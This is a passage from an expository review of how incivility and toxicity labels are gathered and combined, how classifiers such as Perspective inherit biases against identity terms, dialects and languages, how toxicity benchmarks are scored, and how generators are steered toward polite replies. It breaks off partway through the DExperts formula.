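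The vulgar posts included "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt", which attacks nobody. Raters who held traditional values found vulgar posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), and so did conservatives (0.17). For posts in African American English, the rater's race made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. In the study with 571 posts, conservative raters rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

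In these results, conservative raters were more likely than liberal ones to object to swearing and less likely to object to anti-Black content. A larger share of conservative raters in a pool can therefore make its toxicity labels measure tone more and intolerance less, and a larger share of liberal raters can do the opposite.

Vargiu and colleagues found related differences in how people judge politicians' insults. Respondents saw less incivility if they had authoritarian or populist attitudes, felt socially marginalised or scored high on narcissism. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of authoritarian aggression was associated with an incivility rating about 1.9 points lower out of 100. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and several disappeared when the researchers looked at ridicule alone. Still, they suggest that a team could recruit a pool balanced by race and gender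 but not by attitude.

### Ten judgements, four labels

Suppose ten raters judge a comment, seven from group A and three from group B. One rater from group A and all three from group B mark it uncivil.

By majority vote the comment is civil, because only four of the ten objected. The soft label is 0.4. A team could also give the two groups equal weight, by working out the share who objected in each group and averaging the two shares:

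$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{7}+\frac{3}{3}\right)\approx 0.57$$

This is more than half, so the comment now counts as uncivil. The team can keep the 0.57 or round it up to 1.

A classifier learns to reproduce whichever label the team chooses. During training, its error on a comment is commonly calculated as

$$L(p)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where y is the label and p is the classifier's score. The error is smallest when p equals y. Given enough comments like this one, the classifier's score for them will therefore approach the label. If a developer then sets a generator's reward at one minus the score, the same ten judgements can produce very different rewards for writing something similar.

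| Way of combining the judgements | Label the classifier learns | Reward to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 1.00 |
| Soft label | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal weight for the groups, kept as a number | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Equal weight for the groups, rounded | 1 | 0.00 |

With majority vote, the generator receives the full reward even for comments that everyone in group B objects to, so training does not discourage them. If B is a minority in every set of raters, this will happen whenever too few people in group A share its view to form a majority.

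A soft label records the share of raters who objected, but not who they were. If three of the seven raters in group A and one of the three in group B objected to a different comment, its soft label would also be 0.4. But if the two groups were given equal weight, the comment would score 0.38 and count as civil.

Soft labels also measure what share of raters object, not how strongly they object. A comment that every rater finds slightly rude gets a 1, the same as a vicious threat. This is easy to forget once a classifier turns the labels into scores. For example, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the soft labels of Civil Comments to measure the general level of incivility in comments. A score of 0.4 from such a classifier is better read as a guess that four in ten raters would object.

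Equal weighting protects the smaller group, but it makes the result depend on very few people. Each rater in group B counts for more than twice as much as one in group A. If one of the three raters in group B changed their mind, the score would fall from 0.57 to 0.40 and the comment would be labelled civil again. Someone also has to decide which groups deserve equal weight. The same ten people could be divided by age or politics instead, which could give a different result.

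### A model of each rater, and a chosen jury

A team can put off the choice of weights by training a model to predict each rater's answer separately. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) took the idea from film recommendation services, which predict what a viewer will think of a film from that person's past ratings and those of similar viewers. Their data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts how a particular rater would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet, using the comment's text and information about the rater and the groups the rater belongs to.

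On new comments, the model's predictions differed from people's actual ratings by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which gives one score for everybody, and 0.81 for a version of the model given the raters' groups but not their individual identities. Information about the individual therefore helped more than information about the groups, which is consistent with the small average differences between pools that Goyal and colleagues found. The groups still mattered, because the ordinary classifier predicted Black raters' answers less accurately than White raters', with average errors of 1.12 and 0.87 points. The new model reduced these to 0.65 and 0.60.

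The developer then decides how many people the jury should have, such as twelve, and how many should come from each group. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up and takes the median result. The make-up can vary with the subject, so that women get more seats when a comment is about women.

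In the ten-rater example, a jury entirely from group A would give the comment a score of about 0.14, and a jury entirely from group B would give it 1, assuming that other members of each group judged it the same way. With seven seats for A and five for B, the jury would split evenly, and one more seat for B would make the verdict uncivil. The software can search for such tipping points, so a developer can see how much a verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

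Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries for a hypothetical platform. In the 16 juries they analysed, non-White people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the dataset's raters. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The researchers also tested the method against 550 real groups of ten raters. Its predicted average for each group was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier, although the jury model had the advantage of being given the identities of the ten raters.

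The method makes the choice of raters visible, but someone still has to make it. A company whose language model serves people in many countries has no obvious jury to choose, whereas moderators of a single forum can at least ask their members. The jurors' votes are also predictions, so a developer could claim that group B supports a verdict without having consulted anyone in group B.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

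Modelling each rater would be of little use if most disagreement came from mistakes. Some of it clearly does, because people click the wrong button, miss sarcasm or interpret a vague question in different ways. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers, reports that clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement. The jump in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 in the hate speech experiment is consistent with this. Soft labels preserve such mistakes, so if one rater in five misreads a harmless joke, the joke gets a label of 0.2.

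Much of the disagreement between raters follows their politics and beliefs, whereas mistakes should be mostly random. Gordon and colleagues could partly predict how an individual would rate a new comment. Some of the disagreement may only reflect how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which just adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made predictions much more accurate. A strict rater may have higher standards of courtesy or may just use the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

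The success of detailed guidelines also does not prove that the earlier disagreement was error. The 20 people who had the guidelines agreed on whether a tweet met someone else's criteria, but they may have differed as much as before about whether it was hateful.

I think raters sometimes disagree because they misunderstood something and sometimes because their opinions differ, and the counts alone can't distinguish the two. A sarcastic remark that four in ten people misread and a remark about immigrants that four in ten found demeaning both have a soft label of 0.4. A team can separate them to some extent by clarifying its instructions and asking again. If the raters now agree about the sarcastic remark, the original question was probably unclear. If they understand the question and still disagree about the remark on immigrants, a single label would hide a real difference of opinion.

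### Language models as raters

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 language models with three doctoral students trained in political science and 165 crowd workers, all following the same codebooks. Recent models matched the students about as often as the students matched one another, while the crowd workers did considerably worse. These were general political science tasks, and incivility may be harder to label.

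*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, a study of politicians' tweets, tested GPT-4.1 on incivility itself. Four people labelled 1,195 tweets without seeing the model's scores, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. Agreement between the model and the people was 0.74, using a form of kappa that penalises near misses less. The two main coders reached 0.77 with each other on 197 tweets. The model's agreement was 0.80 after the researchers reweighted the tweets to match their usual mix, but the coders' figure apparently was not reweighted, so 0.74 is the fairer comparison.

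GPT-4.1 also missed 35 percent of the tweets that people considered severely uncivil, while 84 percent of its flags were correct. This caution is probably due in part to its instructions to choose the lower score when unsure.

The results were worse in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), where GPT-4.1 identified the targets of uncivil political comments. The researchers measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two raters share divided by the number that either of them used. Two of the authors reached 0.865 with each other on 100 comments. The model reached 0.724 with people in the best setting the researchers tried.

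High overall agreement does not show which people a model agrees with. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with human raters in five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The models' correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. In three of the datasets, the models matched the consensus better than individual raters did.

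Differences by gender and most differences by ethnicity varied between datasets. The only consistent difference was that the models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters. In one dataset, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with White raters and 0.42 with Black raters. Part of that gap may be statistical, because there were fewer Black raters and averages over fewer people are noisier. The researchers also analysed 219,359 individual ratings, which avoids this problem, and found that a smaller gap remained. After they accounted for other factors, the odds of a model exactly matching a rater's label were about 11 percent lower for Black raters than for White raters.

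Gender and ethnicity explained very little of the pattern. The models agreed less with people on comments that divided the human raters, and more with raters who took offence easily. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* likewise found that models and people struggle with the same texts, and that models disagree with each other more on them. A team could therefore run several models to find the comments that most need human raters, but it shouldn't treat the models' votes as a soft label. If four models out of ten call a comment uncivil, the comment is probably borderline, but that doesn't mean four in ten readers would object.

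*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) looked at narrower demographic groups. On three of its datasets, the models it profiled were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied by model.

Asking the model to answer as a member of a particular group is not a reliable remedy. Alipour and colleagues cite early results in which this did not improve agreement, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more personal attributes to the prompt can make agreement worse. A team that wants group B's view of a comment still has to recruit people from group B.

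## What classifiers learn, and their use as a measure

A classifier learns from labelled comments, not from a definition of incivility. Any word that occurs more often in uncivil comments than in civil ones helps it match the labels, whether or not the word is rude. A classifier trained on the football tweets therefore learned to treat football as a sign of abuse. Names for groups of people and features of a dialect cause the same problem.

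### Identity terms

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. In their test data, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

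$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a direct count for the same dataset, in which 57.4 percent of the 868 comments containing the word "gay" were toxic. A classifier using only that word would therefore minimize its error by scoring each of these comments at about 0.57. The other words in "I am a gay man" should lower the score, but the data contained too few such harmless sentences for the classifier to learn that. Toxic comments on Wikipedia also tend to be short, so the sentence's length probably raised its score too.

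The simplest way to find such faults is to change one word and compare the scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that marked "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". Changing a celebrity's name can also change the score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69, so a website that removed everything above 0.7 would delete only the first.

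Dixon and colleagues corrected their classifier by adding the harmless examples it lacked. They checked 51 identity terms and, for those whose examples were most disproportionately toxic, added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. This brought the toxic share for each term down to the average for texts of similar length. They didn't have to label the passages, because encyclopedia articles are almost never toxic. In a check of 1,000, 99.5 percent were harmless.

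They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them harmless, such as "I am a Muslim person, ask me anything", and half toxic, such as "I hate all Muslims". They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the artificial sentences and hardly changed on ordinary comments. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, AUC on the artificial sentences fell to 0.946, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra data.

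AUC can miss this kind of bias if researchers calculate it separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short". Among comments about short people, toxic ones still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC for that group is 0.93, the same as for tall people. Pooling all the comments lowers the AUC to 0.79, because many harmless comments about short people outscore toxic comments about everyone else.

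Other corrections need no new text. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* gives some training comments more weight, so that a mention of a group no longer predicts toxicity in the weighted data. This reduced the bias about as well as adding data did. Garg and colleagues tried "blindness", which hides the identity term from the classifier. This guarantees equal scores for "gay" and "straight", but presumably makes it harder for the classifier to detect "gay" used as an insult.

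### African American English

Correcting for identity terms requires listing them first, and a dialect is much harder to list. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with software that recognises words typical of African American English or of the English common in mostly White areas. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

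Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3 percent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in White-aligned English. For the other classifier, which flagged tweets as abusive, the figures were 26.0 and 4.5 percent.

A developer who checked only the first classifier's accuracy would have missed this, because the classifier agreed with the raters on 94.3 percent of the tweets in African American English and 87.5 percent of the White-aligned ones. Raters had probably labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually agree with the label. The false alarm rates may also be too low, because any harmless tweet that both the raters and the classifier labelled offensive was counted as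 correct.

Perspective had the same tendency. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent, although speakers of African American English don't consider the second sentence toxic. Some of this comes from the definition of incivility, since a rubric that treats all profanity as uncivil would also flag the second sentence. Better training would not help unless the team also changed the rubric.

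Sap and colleagues tried to correct the labels by giving raters more information. Five people judged each of 1,351 tweets in each of three versions of the task. One version gave no information about the writer, another stated the tweet's likely dialect, and a third asked raters to consider the writer's likely race. Raters given no information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. This fell to 33.1 percent when raters were told the likely dialect and 30.1 percent when they were asked to consider race. Only the prompt about race significantly lowered the share of judgements that these tweets offended the rater personally, from 26.9 to 18.0 percent.

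The raters may have understood the tweets better, or they may have just wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. About three quarters of the raters who gave their race were White. Comparing the new labels with labels from people who speak the dialect would help show which explanation is right.

### Three news programmes

Perspective was trained mostly on online comments, but political scientists also used it to measure incivility elsewhere. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether this works for television. They collected 51 transcripts from 17 days in February 2019 on which three programmes all aired: *PBS NewsHour*, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and *Hannity* on Fox News.

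One person read each transcript and marked the turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. An assistant then cut out 219 snippets of about 200 words each: 105 around uncivil turns, 66 around civil ones and 48 at random. Two other people, who did not know why each snippet had been chosen, rated it from 1 to 10 on four scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. The average of these ratings was the snippet's incivility score. The two raters' scores typically differed by about one point.

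| Programme | Snippets | Average human rating (1 to 10) | Average Perspective score (0 to 1) | Turns per show a person marked uncivil | Turns per show scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* | 116 | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* | 44 | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 59 | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

People and Perspective both rated *Hannity* the least civil, but they ranked the other two in opposite orders. The correlation between human and Perspective scores was 0.51 for snippets and 0.29 for whole transcripts. The snippet correlation is probably inflated, because more than three quarters of the snippets came from notably civil or uncivil turns, and clear cases usually raise a correlation.

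Perspective failed to detect incivility expressed through sarcasm. A snippet from an MSNBC programme mocked the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July, suggesting he would next claim to have invented baseball and rap music. People rated its incivility 7.63 out of 10, but Perspective gave it 0.10 out of 1. A passage from *Hannity* that called people "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" got 8.13 from people and 0.80 from Perspective. If the training reward were one minus the Perspective score, the sarcastic passage would receive 0.90, so training could replace open insults with sarcastic ones.

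Perspective also scored harmless language too high. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote … on the page." Words that raised at least one sentence's score to 0.5 or higher included "gay", "Muslim", "women", "killed" and the name "Dick". Jigsaw had already modified Perspective to treat identity terms more fairly, but the correction evidently did not carry over to new sentences. Another 325 inoffensive words, among them "toddler", "her" and "p.m.", had less effect, raising the average score from about 0.09 to more than 0.11. An increase of 0.02 would not matter to a moderator, but it is as large as the gap between PBS and MSNBC in the table.

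The test has some weaknesses. An impassioned speaker can sound agitated without being disrespectful, so the human ratings cover slightly more than incivility. Perspective may also not have processed all of each snippet. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. If that limit already applied when Hede and colleagues ran their test, Perspective left more than half of a typical snippet unscored. Even so, researchers clearly should not have used Perspective's averages to compare news programmes.

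### Separate classifiers and a graph of comments

Sarcasm, name-calling and vulgarity have little vocabulary in common, which is a reason not to expect one score to cover them all. In *Fine-tuning for multi-domain and multi-label uncivil language detection*, Ozler, Kenski and colleagues (2020) compared a joint classifier that gave a comment several labels at once with a set of separate binary classifiers, one for each kind of incivility. The separate classifiers did better. Pooling comments from different sources, such as tweets, news sites and Wikipedia, worked better than more elaborate training schedules.

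Separate scores also let a developer train a generator to stop calling people names without penalising it for words like "damn". Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes, in *Profiling digital hate*, apply a similar idea to Perspective, which scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity as well as toxicity. They combine the more specific scores into measures of incivility and intolerance instead of relying on the toxicity score. This should separate tone from substance better, although no combination can detect politely worded intolerance that all the separate scores miss.

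Chen and Yu tried to improve detection using the relations between comments. Their system converts each Wikipedia comment into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and links comments whose lists are very similar. A graph neural network, a model that combines information from linked items, then scores each comment using its own text and the comments linked to it. They compared the system with 12 language models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and others.

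| Task | AUC of the graph network | Best AUC of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 0.957 | 0.944 (Nova Premier) |
| Aggression | 0.962 | 0.953 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
| Toxicity | 0.970 | 0.963 (Claude Sonnet 4) |

The graph network had the highest AUC each time, but by small margins, and several language models had a slightly higher F1 on personal attacks. Unlike the language models, apparently, the graph network had also trained on thousands of labelled comments from the same corpus, so it could learn what these raters counted as an attack. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

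Chen and Yu conclude that conversational structure helps, but they link comments by similar wording rather than by which comment replies to which. Their result is better evidence that a small model trained on the right labels can compete with a much larger and more expensive one.

### Scoring a language model

Researchers also needed an automatic way to evaluate language models, and Perspective was the obvious choice. It was fast, covered 18 languages, and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

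Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, used Perspective to build a test that later studies widely adopted. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each one in half, using the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, scoring at least 0.5, and about 77,000 are not.

A language model continues each prompt 25 times. It chooses words partly at random, so the continuations differ. Perspective then scores each continuation without the prompt. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ to prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the two main results are

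$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le 25}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le j\le 25}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. The much larger GPT-3 scored almost the same.

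A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that GPT-2 was toxic half the time. If a model wrote something toxic in only 3 percent of its continuations, independently of the prompt, the chance of at least one in 25 would be

$$1-0.97^{25}\approx 0.53$$

Taking the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a model never wrote anything toxic, but Perspective wrongly flagged 2 percent of its continuations. By the same calculation, about 40 percent of prompts would count as having produced toxic text. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster on certain prompts, such as those about religion or sex, which would lower the figure, but the model could still score badly.

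Perspective was also less reliable on machine-written text. Three of the researchers judged 100 human-written documents, and their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83. For 100 passages by GPT-2, the correlation was 0.65.

Scoring only the continuation causes errors in the other direction. If the prompt were "People on welfare should not be allowed to" and the model added "vote, and most taxpayers would agree", the continuation would look harmless.

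### Grading with the tool that supplied the labels

These errors do more harm when the same classifier also helped to train the model. Hartmann and colleagues cite DExperts, a method for steering a generator away from toxic text, which used Perspective both to label its training data and to evaluate its output. Some developers had also used Perspective to remove text before pretraining, so it affected both a model's training data and its evaluation.

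The problem is easier to see if we divide the score of a text $x$ into two parts:

$$s(x)=h(x)+e(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the share of people who would object to the text, and $e(x)$ is the classifier's error. The error is positive for "I am a gay man" and negative for the sarcasm about the fireworks. Training lowers $s$, which it can do by reducing either part. Suppose a model's average score falls from 0.30 to 0.20 because $h$ falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and $e$ falls from 0.05 to zero. Only half of that drop is a real improvement. The other half might come from avoiding words like "gay" and "Muslim", which would also reduce the range of what the model writes. The classifier outputs only the total, so its scores can't show how much of the drop came from each part.

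Human raters can catch the classifier's errors, since they judge $h$ directly. A second classifier helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how much of the reported progress in detoxification is spurious, and they acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature survey. The survey does show how common the use of Perspective might be. Besides the papers that used it to filter text or evaluate language models, 50 of the 241 used it to study online discussion and 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers.

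### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not keep an older version. To measure the effect, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored in February 2023 the prompts from Gehman and colleagues. The number of prompts rated toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way.

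The new version may well have been better. Many of the prompts that no longer counted as toxic contained "black", "white" or "sex", and the largest increases were for prompts with slurs. But old and new results could no longer be compared. The detoxification method UDDIA had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent, and the same output scored 23.6 percent a few months later. A new method scored at that point could have appeared almost ten points better than UDDIA's published result even if it was no better.

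Rescoring also changed rankings. HELM, a public benchmark for language models, added models over time without rescoring the earlier ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of its 37 models, 24 changed position on HELM's main toxicity measure, though the least toxic models were largely unaffected. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic.

Some researchers rescored the continuations but kept the old labels for the prompts. This made models look better than they were, because the version of Perspective that scored the continuations would no longer have rated many of the "toxic" prompts as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing a model's output along with its scores and the date of scoring, and rescoring everything together before comparing methods. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever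 they add a model, since a change in those scores would show that the classifier had changed.

### German tweets and the meaning of 0.7

The same cut-off can also be stricter in one language than in another. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, ran Perspective on about 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English machine translations of them. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English.

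Machine translation might have softened the insults, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Italian tweets. Translating these into English hardly changed their scores, but translating them into German gave results similar to those for the original German tweets. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, although it's very unlikely that the German entries are ruder.

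Perspective also gave German texts a few exact scores repeatedly, and the ten most common made up more than a tenth of all scores. Nogara and colleagues found that neither umlauts nor particular words were responsible, but without access to the model they could not find the cause.

In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a cut-off of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets when they were scored in German than when they were scored in English translation. The median excess across all cut-offs was about 430 percent. Nogara and colleagues report that the gap between a tweet's German and English scores grew with its German score, with a correlation of 0.9. This correlation is less informative than it sounds, because nearly all the English scores were close to zero and the gap was therefore bound to be large wherever the German score was high.

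In other languages, classifiers can instead score abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Training a generator on these scores would penalise it for ordinary German but hardly at all for abusive Hindi.

Even in English, a score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70 percent chance of being toxic. Gehman and colleagues interpreted the scores as probabilities, because Jigsaw had adjusted them for that purpose. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw made the adjustment on data that were half toxic and half not. In a collection where 8 percent of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds are much lower:

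$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.08}{0.92}\approx 0.20$$

Odds of 0.20 correspond to a probability of about 17 percent. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless comments resemble those in Jigsaw's balanced data, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows why counting the texts that score above a fixed cut-off can give a poor estimate of how many are toxic.

### Replacing Perspective

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective at the end of December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. The company is not helping users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old output the way Pozzobon and colleagues recommend.

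To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can use the scores as a fixed reference for studying Perspective or comparing it with other tools, but they can't use the release to score new output from a language model.

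General language models are taking over much of the work of classifying text. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, recommends that its customers switch to its own AI plugin, which it describes as more flexible and cheaper. Detoxify and OpenAI's free moderation service are other options, as are models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take a written policy along with the text. A developer could state in that policy that "damn" is acceptable and sarcasm is not, to target incivility instead of toxicity in general.

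Hartmann and colleagues find faults in all of these. According to its documentation, Detoxify treats profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its service without changing the name, which would repeat the problem Pozzobon and colleagues found. A written policy moves the definition into a prompt, and researchers rarely track versions of their prompts. Researchers who use a language model as the judge should at least publish the prompt and settings.

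Two tools can both return scores from 0 to 1 and still score the same comment very differently. Moderation API, a commercial service, therefore gives bad advice when it tells Perspective's users that they can switch and keep their existing cut-offs because the two tools share that range. When Perspective itself was retrained, its range stayed the same, but almost half the toxic prompts fell below the cut-off.

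The company also offers to validate its scores against a customer's historical data. This is a reasonable test if the data are human decisions about real comments. But if they are old Perspective scores, close agreement would mean only that the new tool had reproduced the old one, including the way it scored "gay" and "I saw his ass yesterday".

A better test starts with new human labels for the text the tool will judge, which for a generator is its own output. The labels should cover every language the model uses, and the raters should include speakers of the dialects being judged. The team can use the labels to choose a new cut-off and to compare false alarms across groups instead of relying on overall accuracy. Pairs of sentences that differ by one word, and examples of sarcasm and polite intolerance, would catch some of the remaining faults. To find out whether the replacement improves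 on Perspective, teams need to run both on the same new texts before the end of the month.

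## Steering a generator by mixing, conditioning, rewarding and activation steering

Developers can steer a generator in several ways using a classifier's scores or the labels used to train it. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, tried three of them on the same early chatbot, trained on 245,000 exchanges from film scripts.

Hardly any pairs of ordinary and polite replies with the same content existed for training the chatbot directly. Niu and Bansal instead trained a classifier on 5,480 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, half labelled polite and half rude, and used it to classify film dialogue. It may have done this poorly, because a version trained only on Wikipedia requests correctly classified 85 percent of other Wikipedia requests but only 70 percent of Stack Exchange requests, and film dialogue presumably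 resembles Wikipedia requests even less.

The labels also measured politeness, which requires more than avoiding incivility. Niu and Bansal point out that some questions, such as "What's your name?", have no natural polite answer. A plain reply is already civil, and making it more polite produces answers such as "My humble name is XX if you would allow me to say so."

### Three routes to a polite reply

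For the mixing method, Niu and Bansal trained a second model only on film lines that the classifier had scored above 0.8. At each step, both models give a probability for every possible next word, and the program takes a weighted average:

$$p = a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_2$$

Here p₁ comes from the dialogue model, p₂ comes from the polite model, and a is the weight on the dialogue model, which Niu and Bansal set to 0.5. Suppose the dialogue model is answering an insult and gives "shut" a probability of 0.30 and "please" 0.10, while the polite model gives them 0.02 and 0.40. Mixing lowers the probability of "shut" to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16 and raises that of "please" to 0.25.

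Conditioning puts the desired tone into the model's input. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, Niu and Bansal placed an artificial word, the politeness label, in front of every conversation and multiplied the label's embedding by the classifier's politeness score for the reply that followed. The model learned to associate a strong label with a polite reply and a weak one with a rude reply. After training, the developer can set the label's strength to control how polite the replies are.

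With rewards, the model writes its own reply and the classifier returns R, the probability that the reply is polite. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{dialogue}} - 2\,(R-0.5)\log p(y)$$

where y is the reply and L_dialogue is the ordinary error on film dialogue, which keeps the replies relevant. A reply with a score of 0.9 becomes more probable, because R − 0.5 is positive, and one with a score of 0.2 becomes less probable. Niu and Bansal also tried replacing the fixed 0.5 with the score of the model's own most likely reply, but the results were worse. They suspect that this pushes the model to be as polite as possible, until it has only a few very polite, very generic things to say.

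Two raters judged each method's replies to 300 conversations on five-point scales for politeness and for dialogue quality (coherence and relevance). For comparison, the researchers included a program that only picked from ten stock phrases, such as "thanks." and "no problem."

| Method | Politeness | Dialogue quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified dialogue model | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Mixing | 3.23 | 3.05 |
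| Politeness label | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Reward | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 |

Mixing made the replies significantly worse without making them significantly more polite. The label and the reward both improved politeness without clearly reducing quality, and the difference in politeness between those two could be due to chance. The program limited to ten stock phrases had the highest politeness score, so a developer who looked only at politeness would have chosen it.

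The label lets one model write in several tones. In a separate test, replies scored 3.70 for politeness with the label at full strength, 3.15 at half strength and 1.19 at zero. When Niu and Bansal used three fixed labels (polite, neutral and rude) instead of a sliding one, the "rude" replies still scored 2.93, close to neutral. A reward pushes the model in only one direction, so a developer who also wanted rude replies would have to train again.

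### Mixing with a civil and a toxic model

Mixing failed partly because the polite model did not take the conversation as input. It would give "please" the same probability whether the other person had asked for help or for the time. Averaging with a at 0.5 also cannot cut a word's probability by more than half, so "shut" would keep at least 0.15 even if the polite model gave it zero probability.

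Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, avoided both problems. They used three models that all read the text so far: the base model they wanted to steer, a model fine-tuned on civil comments and a model fine-tuned on toxic ones. Instead of averaging, they multiplied:

$$\tilde p(w)\;\propto\; p(w)\left(\frac{p^{+}(w)}{p^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

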